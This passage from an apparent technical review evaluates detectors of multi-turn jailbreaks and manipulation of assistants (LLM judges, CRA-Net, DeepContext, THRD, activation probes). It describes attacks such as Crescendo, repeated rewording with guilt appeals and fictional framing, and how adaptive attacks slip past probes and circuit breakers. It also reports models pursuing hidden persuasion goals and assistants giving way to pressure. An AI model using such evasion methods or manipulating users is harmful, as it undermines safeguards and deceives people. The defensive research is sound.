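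During attacks, the model named at least one cue on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. The rate stayed near zero in ordinary conversations. Miah and colleagues conclude that the model names cues in response to manipulation rather than sensitive subjects. However, the ordinary conversations in their training data avoid sensitive subjects. If those in this comparison did too, even a detector that reacted only to the subject would be expected to have a near-zero rate. Refusals rose along with the cues, but measuring how much the cue list contributed to that rise would require a comparison with a model trained without it.

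All the attacks were in English. In the study's limitations, the researchers mention only one target model, Llama 3.1 8B, but they also trained Qwen3 8B the same way and reduced average attack success from 77.0% to 13.8%. Both are small open models. A company that rents a closed model may not be able to train it this way. It could give the cue list and the two readings to a separate LLM judge, but the results do not show how well that would work. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the list could try to avoid its cues.

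The shop would also have to change the scale, defining the harmful reading in terms of its own return policy. TRACE learned to recognise requests for seriously harmful content, so it would probably count an improper refund for a coat as harmless.

### LLM judges on subtle cases

Some of the best evidence on how judges handle subtle cases comes from conversations in which the AI system may be the manipulator. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 LLMs as judges of conversations with Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. Users had posted screenshots of the conversations on Reddit. The final set contains 2,123 conversations, each labelled either "no harm" or as one of eight kinds of harm. The judges read the text and chose from the same nine labels.

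The best of the 20 judges reached only 75% precision on the manipulation label, while only one judge fell below 80% for sexual behaviour and two for substance abuse. Manipulation was rare in the set, which lowers precision. Each conversation could also have only one label, so a judge could be marked wrong for choosing "manipulation" when the official label was "control", even if both applied. These problems may explain some of the gap, but the results are still consistent with judges doing better when harm is explicit.

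The judges also differed greatly in how many of the 465 harmless conversations they wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Correct label, all conversations | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 23% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 78–79% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 53% | 3% |

Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417 of the 465 conversations, yet its overall accuracy still looks respectable because more than three-quarters of them were harmful. Qwen3 4B had the lowest false-positive rate, but it identified the type of harm only slightly more often than a program that labelled every conversation "sexual behaviour", which would have been right about 48% of the time. An operator who looked at only one of these measures could choose a judge that flags nearly every conversation or one that often misidentifies harm.

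The false-positive rates probably do not apply to ordinary traffic. Ren and colleagues screened 43,851 conversations with six LLMs and kept only those that at least four called unsafe, so the harmless ones in the set should be unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. But the published figures don't fully fit that description. If at least four models had flagged each harmless conversation, the six false-positive rates would add up to at least 400%, but they add up to 268%. The screening and the final test may have used different parts of the models' answers, since each model gave both a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a category.

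The correct labels are uncertain too. One person labeled all the conversations and then revised the labels while able to see the models' predictions, which may have made the judges look more accurate than they are. Before the revision, that person's labels agreed moderately with the models' most common answer (Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

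Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, had similar trouble with an LLM judge for detecting eight manipulative cues. The judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples labeled by outside experts. They then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked ordinary raters to label it. The new judge agreed with those raters only 57.3% of the time.

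It isn't clear whether the judge or the ordinary raters were wrong. When experts labeled some of the hard cases, they agreed more with the judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) than with the ordinary raters (−0.046), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. That is possible, but 0.15 is very low and the sample was small. The safer conclusion is that people disagree about what counts as manipulation in borderline cases, so no detector can score well against all of them.

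Using separate labels for the request, the policy and the wording partly avoids this problem. Two people may disagree about whether a message is manipulative and still agree that it blames the assistant and asks for something the policy forbids.

### Frequent cues and effective cues

Even a perfect cue detector would not show which cues matter. Akbulut and colleagues mainly tested whether a model that tries to manipulate people succeeds. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investment and health. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. Others read information cards that favoured one side. The participants rated their views before and after, and could then act on them, for example by donating part of their payment.

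In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, the judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attacks on an outside group.

Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or do what the model was steering them towards in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so in conversations with attacks on outsiders or attempts to make them doubt their surroundings. People may recognise fear and guilt as pressure and resist them. Or the model may have used fear when participants were already unconvinced. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some could be due to chance.

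The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence, because participants were assigned to them at random. On public policy, the version with more than three times as many replies containing cues did not change significantly more minds. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cues, but it suggests that counting cues is a poor way to estimate influence.

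Shen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing earlier detection methods. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in most conditions had a hidden aim, and measured how far each person's belief moved on a 100-point scale. They then ran the prompts from earlier detection methods on every conversation. Eight of the nine resulting scores did not correlate significantly with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. When they instead asked four LLMs to predict each person's final belief, the correlations between predicted and actual change were 0.38 to 0.46. They note that the earlier methods may still be good at their original task of identifying tactics in text.

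A third study, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the result on guilt. It had 13 models advise a simulated user and scored the conversations for 15 tactics. Emotional blackmail had the strongest association with the user's loss of independent judgment, with a correlation of −0.81. However, GPT-4o played the user and also scored both the tactics and the user's resistance. A judge that detects emotional blackmail might rate the user as less independent for that reason alone. The correlation also uses 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, which can make a relationship look much stronger than it is in individual conversations.

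The experiment with real participants deserves more weight for predicting how people respond. Neither study establishes how an assistant responds to a guilt appeal from a customer, and in the sycophancy experiment described earlier, the crude guilt appeal had the lowest success rate. In both studies, how often a tactic was used was a poor guide to its effect. In Yue and colleagues' simulation, the three most common tactics had little or no association with lost resistance, while rare ones, such as inventing facts or faking authority, were associated with the steepest losses per point of intensity.

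The shop could measure this for its own assistant by using its matched test conversations to add one cue at a time to the same forbidden request and count how often the assistant complies. A cue that appears often but never changes the outcome would count little toward an alert.

### Sarcasm, role-play, dialect and culture

Sarcasm reverses the apparent tone of a message. A customer whose parcel is three weeks late may praise the shop's wonderful speed, and a detector that relies on a word list will score the message as positive. The detector needs information about the delay to recognise the complaint.

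Papers disagree about how well LLMs detect sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes LLMs as the best available method, though sensitive to prompt wording and weak on cultural nuance. *The Register Gap* (2026), a study of Nigerian public discussion, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 did worse than smaller models trained specifically to detect sarcasm. It adds that step-by-step reasoning can make the results worse. The papers may disagree because they draw on different models and tests. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

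Role-play causes the opposite error, in which judges flag harmless conversations. In one conversation from *AICompanionBench*, a user and Replika were telling a story in which a man drags someone away, and some judges labeled it physical aggression. TRACE rightly lists fictional framing as a manipulation cue, so judges can't simply ignore fiction. They have to assess whether the content would still be dangerous outside the story. Working instructions for a weapon would be, unlike an imaginary kidnapping.

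Dialect can change the meaning of a message without changing its subject. According to *The Register Gap*, Nigerian speakers often mark sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin, and benchmarks built from English-only text do not capture this. A detector that doesn't recognise the switch could take a joke as hostility or miss a complaint. Translating messages into Standard English before checking them could make these errors more likely by removing the switch.

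This is a plausible cause of unequal error rates, but it doesn't show that they exist. Ren and colleagues report one false-positive rate for each judge, with no breakdown by users' dialect or background. In 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in how often participants changed their beliefs or acted on them. These are differences in how people respond to the model, and they could exist even if the cue detector were equally accurate everywhere. They do mean that a cue's measured effect in one country may be a poor guide to its effect in another.

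An operator can check whether a detector treats groups of users unequally by calculating the false-positive rate for each group. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations in Standard English and 20% of those that mix in Pidgin. If few customers use Pidgin, the combined rate could still be close to 10%, even though those customers face twice the risk of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 200 harmless conversations from each group. It could ask speakers of each dialect to write them, which would avoid recording the background of real customers.

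The people who label these conversations also need to know the dialect. If they mistake the same jokes for threats, they will mark the detector's false alarms as correct, and the two groups may appear to have equal error rates.

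## Scoring how a conversation develops

A detector of tone or hints labels one message at a time, even if it needs earlier turns to interpret that message. The customer wore down the shop's agent by asking again after every refusal, so a detector of such pressure has to combine what happened over several turns into one score. The five main designs differ in how much of the conversation they keep and in what form.

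| Design | What it uses at each new turn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The full text so far | A few telling lines in a long, harmless conversation |
| Sliding window | The text of the last few turns | Anything earlier |
| Hand-built signals | A few measurements chosen by engineers, such as how often the model has refused | Anything they chose not to measure |
| Recurrent state | A fixed-length list of numbers, updated with each message | Details that later updates overwrite |
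| Hierarchical attention | A numerical summary of each message, plus the words in it | Text beyond its length limits |

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn is the only design that discards nothing, but it requires the most computation. Over a 40-turn conversation, it processes 820 turns of text, compared with 190 for a five-turn window and 40 for a detector that updates a state.

A sliding window keeps the computation per turn constant, but Albrethsen and colleagues point out that an attack can span more turns than the window covers. If the shop used a five-turn window and its agent's last refusal was ten turns earlier, the customer's next request would look like his first.

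More text doesn't necessarily help, however. Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B as a judge of multi-turn jailbreaks. With only the last four messages, it caught 36.2% of them. They then had it give three verdicts on each whole conversation, based on the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak patterns. Requiring two positive verdicts caught 37.0% of the jailbreaks. Requiring only one caught 47.1%, but the false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 5.8%. The instructions changed along with the amount of text, so this isn't a clean test of window length, but it suggests that the window wasn't the judge's main problem.

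### Three signals calculated from the transcript

Mishra and colleagues propose three signals that a program can calculate after every turn.

The first is the distance from the opening topic. A small language model converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *e*₀ is the embedding of the user's stated purpose and *e*ₜ is the embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn *t*, the signal is

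*S*₁(*t*) = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so *S*₁ is 0 if the topic has not changed and about 1 if the conversation has moved to something unrelated. *S*₁ measures how much the topic has changed, whether or not the new topic is harmful.

The second signal is accumulated disclosure. The program looks for people, organisations and places in the model's replies and records which details about each the model has revealed. Each detail has a weight for its sensitivity: 0.05 if public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The signal is

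*S*₂(*t*) = Σ *w* × *a*² ÷ Σ *w*ₘₐₓ

For each person or organisation, *w* is the total weight of the details revealed so far, *a* is the share of possible details revealed, and *w*ₘₐₓ is the total weight if the model revealed everything. Squaring *a* makes the score rise faster as a profile nears completion.

Suppose someone is collecting details about one of the shop's customers. The shop tracks six details: name, employer and job (public), location and schedule (confidential), and contact details (restricted), with a total weight of 0.90. Once they have the three public details, *S*₂ is 0.15 × 0.5² ÷ 0.90, or 0.04. Once they also have the location and schedule, it rises to 0.55 × (5/6)² ÷ 0.90, or 0.42.

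The formula has a weakness that an operator should fix. If the conversation also names a second person but reveals nothing else about them, the denominator doubles and the score falls from 0.42 to 0.21, although the first customer is just as exposed. Scoring each person separately and taking the highest score would fix this.

The third signal is the most relevant to conversational pressure, because it measures whether the model is refusing less often. The program labels each reply as a refusal or not, fits a straight line to the labels in the last few turns (six by default), and reverses the sign of the slope:

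*S*₃(*t*) = −slope of the refusal labels

Mishra and colleagues define the label in two opposite ways, but the signal only works as intended if a refusal is 1 and any other reply is 0. If the model refuses three times and then complies three times, the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The turn numbers average 3.5 and the labels average 0.5. Multiplying each turn number's difference from 3.5 by its label's difference from 0.5 and adding the results gives −4.5. The squared differences of the turn numbers add up to 17.5. The slope is −4.5 ÷ 17.5, or −0.257, and the signal is the slope with its sign reversed, +0.257.

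The table follows a model that stops refusing and never starts again.

| Last six replies | *S*₃ |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.143 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.229 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.257 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.229 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.143 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The signal rises with the first concession, although Mishra and colleagues state that it stays at zero until a full window has passed. It then falls back to zero while the model is still complying, so the operator should keep the highest value reached. The steepest possible fall across six labels is 0.257, so the signal cannot reach the suggested warning level of 0.35 once the window is full.

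A model that never refused also scores 0, so the signal misses it. This gap is serious because an assistant that gives way early may never have refused. In the sycophancy study, 84% of the conversations that ended in agreement with the user were already in agreement by the reply to the first push.

### Why the weighted sum performed poorly

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum. The default is

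CRA(*t*) = 0.35 × *S*₁/2 + 0.45 × *S*₂ + 0.20 × σ(κ*S*₃)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and κ controls how sharply it responds. The suggested warning level is 0.45.

With these weights, pressure alone can't trigger a warning. The customer with the coat keeps talking about the same refund and learns nothing about anyone, so the first two terms are close to zero. The third can't exceed 0.20, no matter how sharply the refusals fall. But Mishra and colleagues advise giving the third signal more weight in customer service assistants because of the risk of social engineering.

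The formula also raises the score when the refusal rate is steady, because σ(0) is 0.5. A conversation with no change should therefore score at least 0.10. But the researchers' simulated harmless conversations scored between 0.06 and 0.09, so their software probably does not follow the printed formula exactly.

On their first benchmark, which had three types of attack and closely matched harmless conversations, the default sum reached an AUROC of 0.598. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. On a later version with five types of attack, its AUROC was 0.523, barely better than chance. Searching for better weights raised this to 0.784, with 95% of the weight on the refusal signal.

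That result seems to favour the refusal signal, but removing it from the default sum on the first benchmark left the AUROC unchanged at 0.598. The sum perfectly separated one type of attack, in which the user gradually conditions the model to comply, from its harmless counterparts, but so did distance from the opening topic alone. The artificial attacks must have moved further from their opening topics than the harmless conversations did, whereas a customer who keeps asking for the same refund would stay close to the opening topic.

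Real conversations cause the opposite problem. When the researchers compared 750 attacks with 132 ordinary chats of the same length, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.083, meaning it nearly always rated the ordinary chat as riskier than the attack. They attribute this to ordinary chats covering a wide range of subjects, which increases their distance from the opening topic.

The refusal labels are also weak because the program assigns them by looking for keywords. A support assistant can decline a refund without using any typical refusal phrase, for example by offering to explain the policy again. Mishra and colleagues compared their keyword measure with Llama Guard on 200 samples, and the two agreed on 11.5%, with a kappa of 0.00.

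This result is less informative than it looks, because Llama Guard labelled the text as safe or unsafe, not as a refusal. Kappa would also be zero, with agreement this low, if the keyword measure had flagged every sample. That could have happened if the program counted a score of exactly 0.5 as reaching the threshold, since σ converts a flat refusal rate to 0.5. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on the keyword measure, but it doesn't show how many refusals the keywords miss.

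### Learning how to combine the signals

CRA-Net replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network. After each turn, it receives eight numbers: the three signals, the reply's length, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned people and organisations, the estimated probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from an existing turn-level filter. It combines them with a stored state from the previous turn and outputs the probability that the conversation is unsafe. This lets it learn, for example, that a change of topic matters more when disclosures are also increasing.

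In training, every turn of a harmful conversation is labeled "unsafe", but errors on later turns count more. In an eight-turn conversation, an error on the last turn counts eight times as much as one on the first. This weighting puts less pressure on the network to classify an innocent opening as dangerous.

A network like this can also learn shortcuts, such as counting turns if attacks in the training data are longer than harmless chats. To discourage this, the researchers added a second output that predicts the turn count from the network's internal state, and trained the network to make that prediction fail. Another version, CRA-Net DA, does the same for attack type.

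They then had GPT-4o mini reword the benchmark's templates while keeping everything else the same. The table compares each detector's results on 240 test conversations from each version. The false-positive rates are those at a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks.

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, reworded | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
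| CRA-Net without either correction | 0.881 | 0.931 | 45% | 24% |
| CRA-Net, corrected for length | 0.993 | 0.829 | 1% | 43% |
| CRA-Net DA, corrected for length and attack type | 0.919 | 0.919 | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

The version that scored nearly perfectly on the original text had learned much of that text's wording. After the rewording, it wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net DA because its AUROC did not change. That is reasonable, but the version without corrections had a slightly higher AUROC on the reworded text, and the test is too small to rank the two with confidence. CRA-Net also did well on attacks from an outside collection, though it often fails on types of attack missing from its training data.

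The network takes 0.2 milliseconds to process an eight-turn conversation on an ordinary processor. Calculating the three signals takes much longer, at 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn conversation, because the program recalculates them from the beginning each time. Storing the earlier results should remove most of that growth.

### DeepContext's running memory

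DeepContext, Highflame's detector, uses features learned in training instead of measurements chosen by engineers. A language encoder converts each user message into an embedding, giving more weight to words that its training has linked to attacks. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), the same kind of network that CRA-Net uses, then combines the embedding with a stored state that represents the conversation so far.

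In the formulas below, *e* is the embedding of the new message and *h* is the previous state. *W*, *U* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

| Step | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Update gate | *z* = σ(*W*₁*e* + *U*₁*h* + *b*₁) | Decides how much of the state to replace |
| Reset gate | *r* = σ(*W*₂*e* + *U*₂*h* + *b*₂) | Decides how much of the old state to use in the proposed one |
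| Proposed state | *c* = tanh(*W*₃*e* + *U*₃(*r* ⊙ *h*) + *b*₃) | Combines the new message with the relevant history |
| New state | *h*ₙₑᵥᵥ = (1 − *z*) ⊙ *h* + *z* ⊙ *c* | Mixes the old and proposed states |

A simplified example, with one number in place of the full state, shows how the memory works. Suppose the old state is 0.2, a suspicious message produces a proposed state of 0.9, and the update gate is 0.3. The new state is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.41. If the next message is harmless, with a proposed state of 0.1 and a gate of 0.1, the state falls only to 0.38, so the effect of a suspicious message can last through harmless turns.

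A final classifier receives both the new state and the embedding of the latest message. The embedding lets it detect an explicit attack even when the earlier conversation was harmless.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained the detector on 437,058 sequences, about a fifth of them malicious. In their comparison with existing products, it reached an F1 of 0.84 and a recall of 0.83. It took 4.24 turns on average to flag an attack, and half the attacks had seven turns or fewer. The study does not report whether the model gave a harmful reply before the detector flagged the attack. A detector can also have a low average because it catches only the obvious attacks. Qwen3Guard averaged 3.12 turns but caught just 36% of attacks.

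Each check took 19 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 474 on an ordinary one. The researchers present this speed as a decisive advantage over larger guard models, but they measured Llama Guard 4 at 43 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard at 64, and a person waiting for a chat reply would not notice either delay. They report 125 milliseconds for Granite Guardian in one place and 1,430 in another.

DeepContext wasn't compared with a version that had the same encoder and training but no recurrent memory, so the results don't establish that the memory explains its higher accuracy.

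### Attention across messages and words

Hu and colleagues use a detector that, unlike DeepContext, takes both sides of the conversation as input. Its method, hierarchical attention, works at two levels. An encoder first processes each message separately, producing one embedding for the whole message and one for each token. A second network then compares the message embeddings, using the order of the messages and who wrote each one. It can also draw on individual token embeddings from any message.

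The detector works in two levels to avoid comparing every word in the conversation with every other word. It accepts up to 24 messages of 256 tokens, or 6,144 tokens in all. Processing them together would take about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network. Encoding the messages separately takes about 1.6 million, and the second level adds roughly 150,000. A live system could also store the embeddings of old messages and encode only the new one.

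The detector reads at most 24 messages, or twelve turns. In longer conversations it keeps the most recent ones, so it also has a sliding window. Messages in the test averaged about 211 tokens, which suggests that many exceeded the 256-token limit and lost some of their text.

The table gives the detailed results on their 14,038 test conversations, 42% of them jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 as published | False-positive rate |
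|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.939 | 2.8% |
| Same encoder, message embeddings averaged | 75.6% | 92.1% | Not given | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.869 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 0.768 | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 91.7% | 0.719 | 3.8% |

The published F1 score is 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, and the false-positive rate is about half as high. However, Claude's published recall and precision give an F1 of 0.840, not the reported 0.869, so the difference should be about 0.10.

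The model in the table's second row uses the same encoder but averages the message embeddings, so it can't use their order. It still nearly matches Claude's recall and has a lower false-positive rate. Training on 98,626 labelled conversations was therefore enough to bring even this crude design close to Claude, and attention across messages added a further 16.5 percentage points of recall.

That training also gave the detector an advantage over Claude. The researchers generated 55% of the test's jailbreaks, including types they had also generated for training, such as a single harmful request inserted late in a harmless conversation. They removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, so the detector couldn't simply copy answers from it, but it had still been trained on the same kinds of attack. Claude had no such training, and the researchers don't report the instructions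 they gave it.

The detector also received every part of the conversation except the assistant's final reply. Hu and colleagues define a measure of how early a detector raises the alarm but do not report results for it. They also do not report delay or cost.

### Scoring without training

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for operators who have no labelled conversations. In three separate tasks, an ordinary LLM rates the risk of the current request from 1 to 5, judges whether the conversation so far is safe, and judges whether the model's last reply might help someone cause harm. A formula then combines the three answers.

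The score for a turn is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × √(α*J*ₕ² + β*J*ᵣ²)

*R* is the rating of the current request. *J*ₕ and *J*ᵣ are the judgments of the history and the reply from the previous turn. Each is 0 for a judgment of safe and a fixed positive number otherwise. The bracket reduces the influence of the history as the current request becomes more dangerous, since a request rated 5 needs no further evidence. A score of up to 2.0 leads to a normal answer, a score above 3.5 leads to a refusal, and any score in between leads to a restricted answer.

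Suppose the fixed number is 2, and α and β are both 0.5. A request rated 2 would score 2.0 on its own. If the history looked unsafe, the same request would score 2 + 0.75 × 1.41, or 3.06, and the model would give a restricted answer. If the last reply also looked harmful, the score would be 3.5, right at the limit for a refusal.

The method adds a penalty if the score has risen for three turns, but the rule as written also applies when the score stays the same. A customer whose requests all rate 2 could therefore move into the middle band just by continuing the conversation.

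Ma and colleagues tested the defence on two small open models with two automated multi-turn attacks. The attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time with no defence and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with this one. In one of these tests, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 26.1% when they removed the judgment of the history, and to 17.1% when they removed the judgment of the last reply. This is good evidence that information from earlier turns helps, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

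There is little evidence that the order of the turns matters, though. Shuffling the history raised attack success from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The share of harmless prompts that the models refused rose by 2.8 percentage points on both, to 12.4% and 18.8%. But those prompts were single messages, so the test did not measure how often the method wrongly flags a long, harmless conversation. This matters because after one refusal, the system rejects every later message without checking it. The reply judgment also takes effect one turn late, so an agent could already have issued a refund by then.

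The checks are slow, adding about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other. Judging the history takes most of that time.

### A trained detector or a strong model with the full transcript

The specially trained detectors were more accurate in the two vendors' tests, which included kinds of attack the detectors had been trained on. But in Mishra and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini with the full transcript did better than every version of CRA-Net and was unaffected by the rewording, though the test was probably too easy for it. A trained detector seems most likely to do better when the operator can collect many examples of the attacks it expects.

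General models are also improving at this task. Recall rose from 59% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 66% with Sonnet 4.5 and 78% with Opus 4.7. The false-positive rate also rose, from 3.8% to 5.8%, so some of the improvement may come from flagging conversations more readily.

The trained detectors are faster. DeepContext needs 19 milliseconds per turn, while Mishra and colleagues put the GPT-4o mini judge at one to three seconds per conversation. The longer delay would be tiresome before every chat reply but acceptable before an agent issues a refund. An operator could also run the judge in the background and use its verdict on the next turn.

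Cost is a weaker objection to GPT-4o mini than the researchers suggest. They estimate about $0.0003 per conversation and conclude that the model can't be used even at moderate scale, but at that price, checking a million conversations once each costs $300. Checking eight-turn conversations after every turn means processing about 4.5 times as much text, which would cost roughly $1,350. A stronger model would cost more, but a trained detector also costs money, for labelled data and for retraining when attacks change. The researchers' concern about sending whole conversations to another company is more persuasive, although an operator could avoid this by running an open model itself.

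The shop might also prefer an LLM judge because an operator can give it the refund policy and change that policy the next day. DeepContext and the hierarchical detector were trained on examples of jailbreaks, and a refund for an old coat is unlikely to resemble many of them. A service worried mainly about requests for weapons or malware has much more relevant training data available, and could reasonably choose a trained detector and have a judge review what it flags.

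### Which designs measure pressure

None of these four systems scores emotional pressure separately, and none of the studies reports how well its system detects such pressure. Some of the systems are more likely than others to detect it indirectly.

| Method | What it measures | Relation to emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the opening topic | Change of subject | None |
| Accumulated disclosure | Details revealed about people and organisations | None |
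| Falling refusals | Change in the model's replies | Measures a possible effect of pressure, whatever caused it |
| CRA-Net | A learned combination of these signals and a few others | Mainly through the refusal measures |
| DeepContext | Patterns in the user's messages | May recognise emotional wording if it occurred in training attacks |
| Hierarchical detector | Patterns in both sides of the conversation | Some training attacks included emotional appeals |
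| THRD | An LLM's judgments of the request, history and last reply | Could include pressure if the operator added it to the instructions |

The hierarchical detector comes closest. In about 10% of its training jailbreaks, the user keeps rewording a refused request, sometimes with an emotional appeal, until the model complies. But the test set has no separate category for these conversations, and few of its harmless conversations have emotional content. The detector could therefore score well overall while missing guilt appeals and raising false alarms on grieving customers.

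Only one of the three hand-built signals, falling refusals, would respond to the conversation with the coat customer. The agent refuses three times and then agrees, so the refusal labels are 1, 1, 1, 0 and the signal is +0.30, but the signal rises only after the agent has agreed.

An earlier warning would have to measure the pressure itself. Mishra and colleagues mention repetition and pressure as signals an operator could add, but don't define or test either. The program could store each request the model refuses and use the embeddings they already use to score each later message by how close it is to that request. On Monday, the score would have risen at the customer's second request, two turns before the agent agreed. A student who asks for the same explanation five times would not raise the score, because the tutor never refused. However, a customer who repeats a request because the shop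 wrongly refused it would raise the score as much as one trying to wear the agent down, so the program would still need to check the request against the policy.

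## Using the model's internal activations as a signal

Almost every detector described so far relies on text alone. Researchers have also tried to detect misuse directly from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes the text.

### How a probe works and who can use one

An LLM turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using the tokens before it. A layer's activations are the lists it produces, each of which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B. A single number rarely has an obvious meaning, but similar content tends to produce similar lists, so a program can learn to tell some kinds of content apart.

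A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. To build one, a team runs harmful and harmless examples through the model, saves the activations from one layer and fits the classifier to the labels. The model itself does not change. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, use logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the list. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

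*s* = *a* · *w*

If an activation had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, and the weights were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, the score would be 0.2 − 0.1 + 1.2, or 1.3. The probe flags the text if the score reaches a threshold.

Only someone who runs a model can collect its activations. Customers who use a closed model over the internet normally receive only its replies. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) tests a detector for leaked credentials and has to leave out the activation component for such models. The companies that own these models can collect the activations, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses probes as misuse monitors that need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. A shop that rents its assistant could run an open model alongside it and probe that one, but it would have to pay for a second model, and the activations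 would not come from its own assistant.

### A harmful reply that looks harmless inside the model

Probes can be extremely accurate on single messages. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompt-reply pairs to train and test probes on the activations for each token of the replies. They did this for the ordinary Llama 3 8B and for a version with "circuit breakers", extra training that changes the model's activations for harmful content so that the model stops producing it. The probes were 99.7% accurate on the ordinary model and 99.9% accurate on the version with circuit breakers. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training set and the test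 set.

The researchers, all at Microsoft, then applied the probes to Crescendo, an attack that opens with innocent questions and uses the model's replies to approach a forbidden subject. In a detailed study of five successful attacks, they kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many earlier turns the model received with it. The probes usually classified a much smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful once one earlier turn was included, and that share tended to keep falling as more turns were added. With the whole conversation included, the activations were closer to those of harmless replies. The history must have caused the shift, since the words of the reply never changed.

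Circuit breakers act on the same internal patterns, and they also failed to stop many multi-turn attacks. An LLM scored 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on a model with circuit breakers as successful. In an earlier test by the inventors of circuit breakers, single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The 54.2% figure is approximate because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the LLM did not always apply their definition of success.

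A probe that reads the model's activations can miss the same attacks as a filter outside the model. If each misses 40% of attacks, using both lets through 16% when their misses are unrelated, but still 40% when they miss the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from adaptive attacks, which alter a prompt to get past defences. The probe also distinguished two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.79, so it had probably learned something about the style of its training data as well as about harm.

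The study provides limited evidence because it covers only five conversations with one small model and a hardened version of it. Its probes were also trained only on single-turn examples, so their failure doesn't prove that the activations contain no trace of the attack. A probe trained on whole conversations might have found one.

The probes usually classified more of the reply as harmful when the model received it with only the last question. This suggests that an operator could check each reply with little extra compute by processing it a second time without the earlier turns. The check would help with replies that are dangerous on their own, such as instructions for a weapon, but not with a politely worded refund, because the text of that reply looks harmless.

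### Activation velocity

Das and Fioretto, of the University of Virginia, trained on whole conversations to stop agents from disclosing private information to the wrong person. In their main test, an agent holds a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent, who is allowed to learn about the policy and the latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history.

They call the change in the model's internal state from one turn to the next its activation velocity. If *a*ₜ is the activation after the model has processed the conversation up to the user's message at turn *t*, then

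*v*ₜ = *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁

A probe learns weights *w* that separate the velocities in attacks from those in harmless conversations. The score for the conversation, called cumulative drift, adds up the weighted velocities so far:

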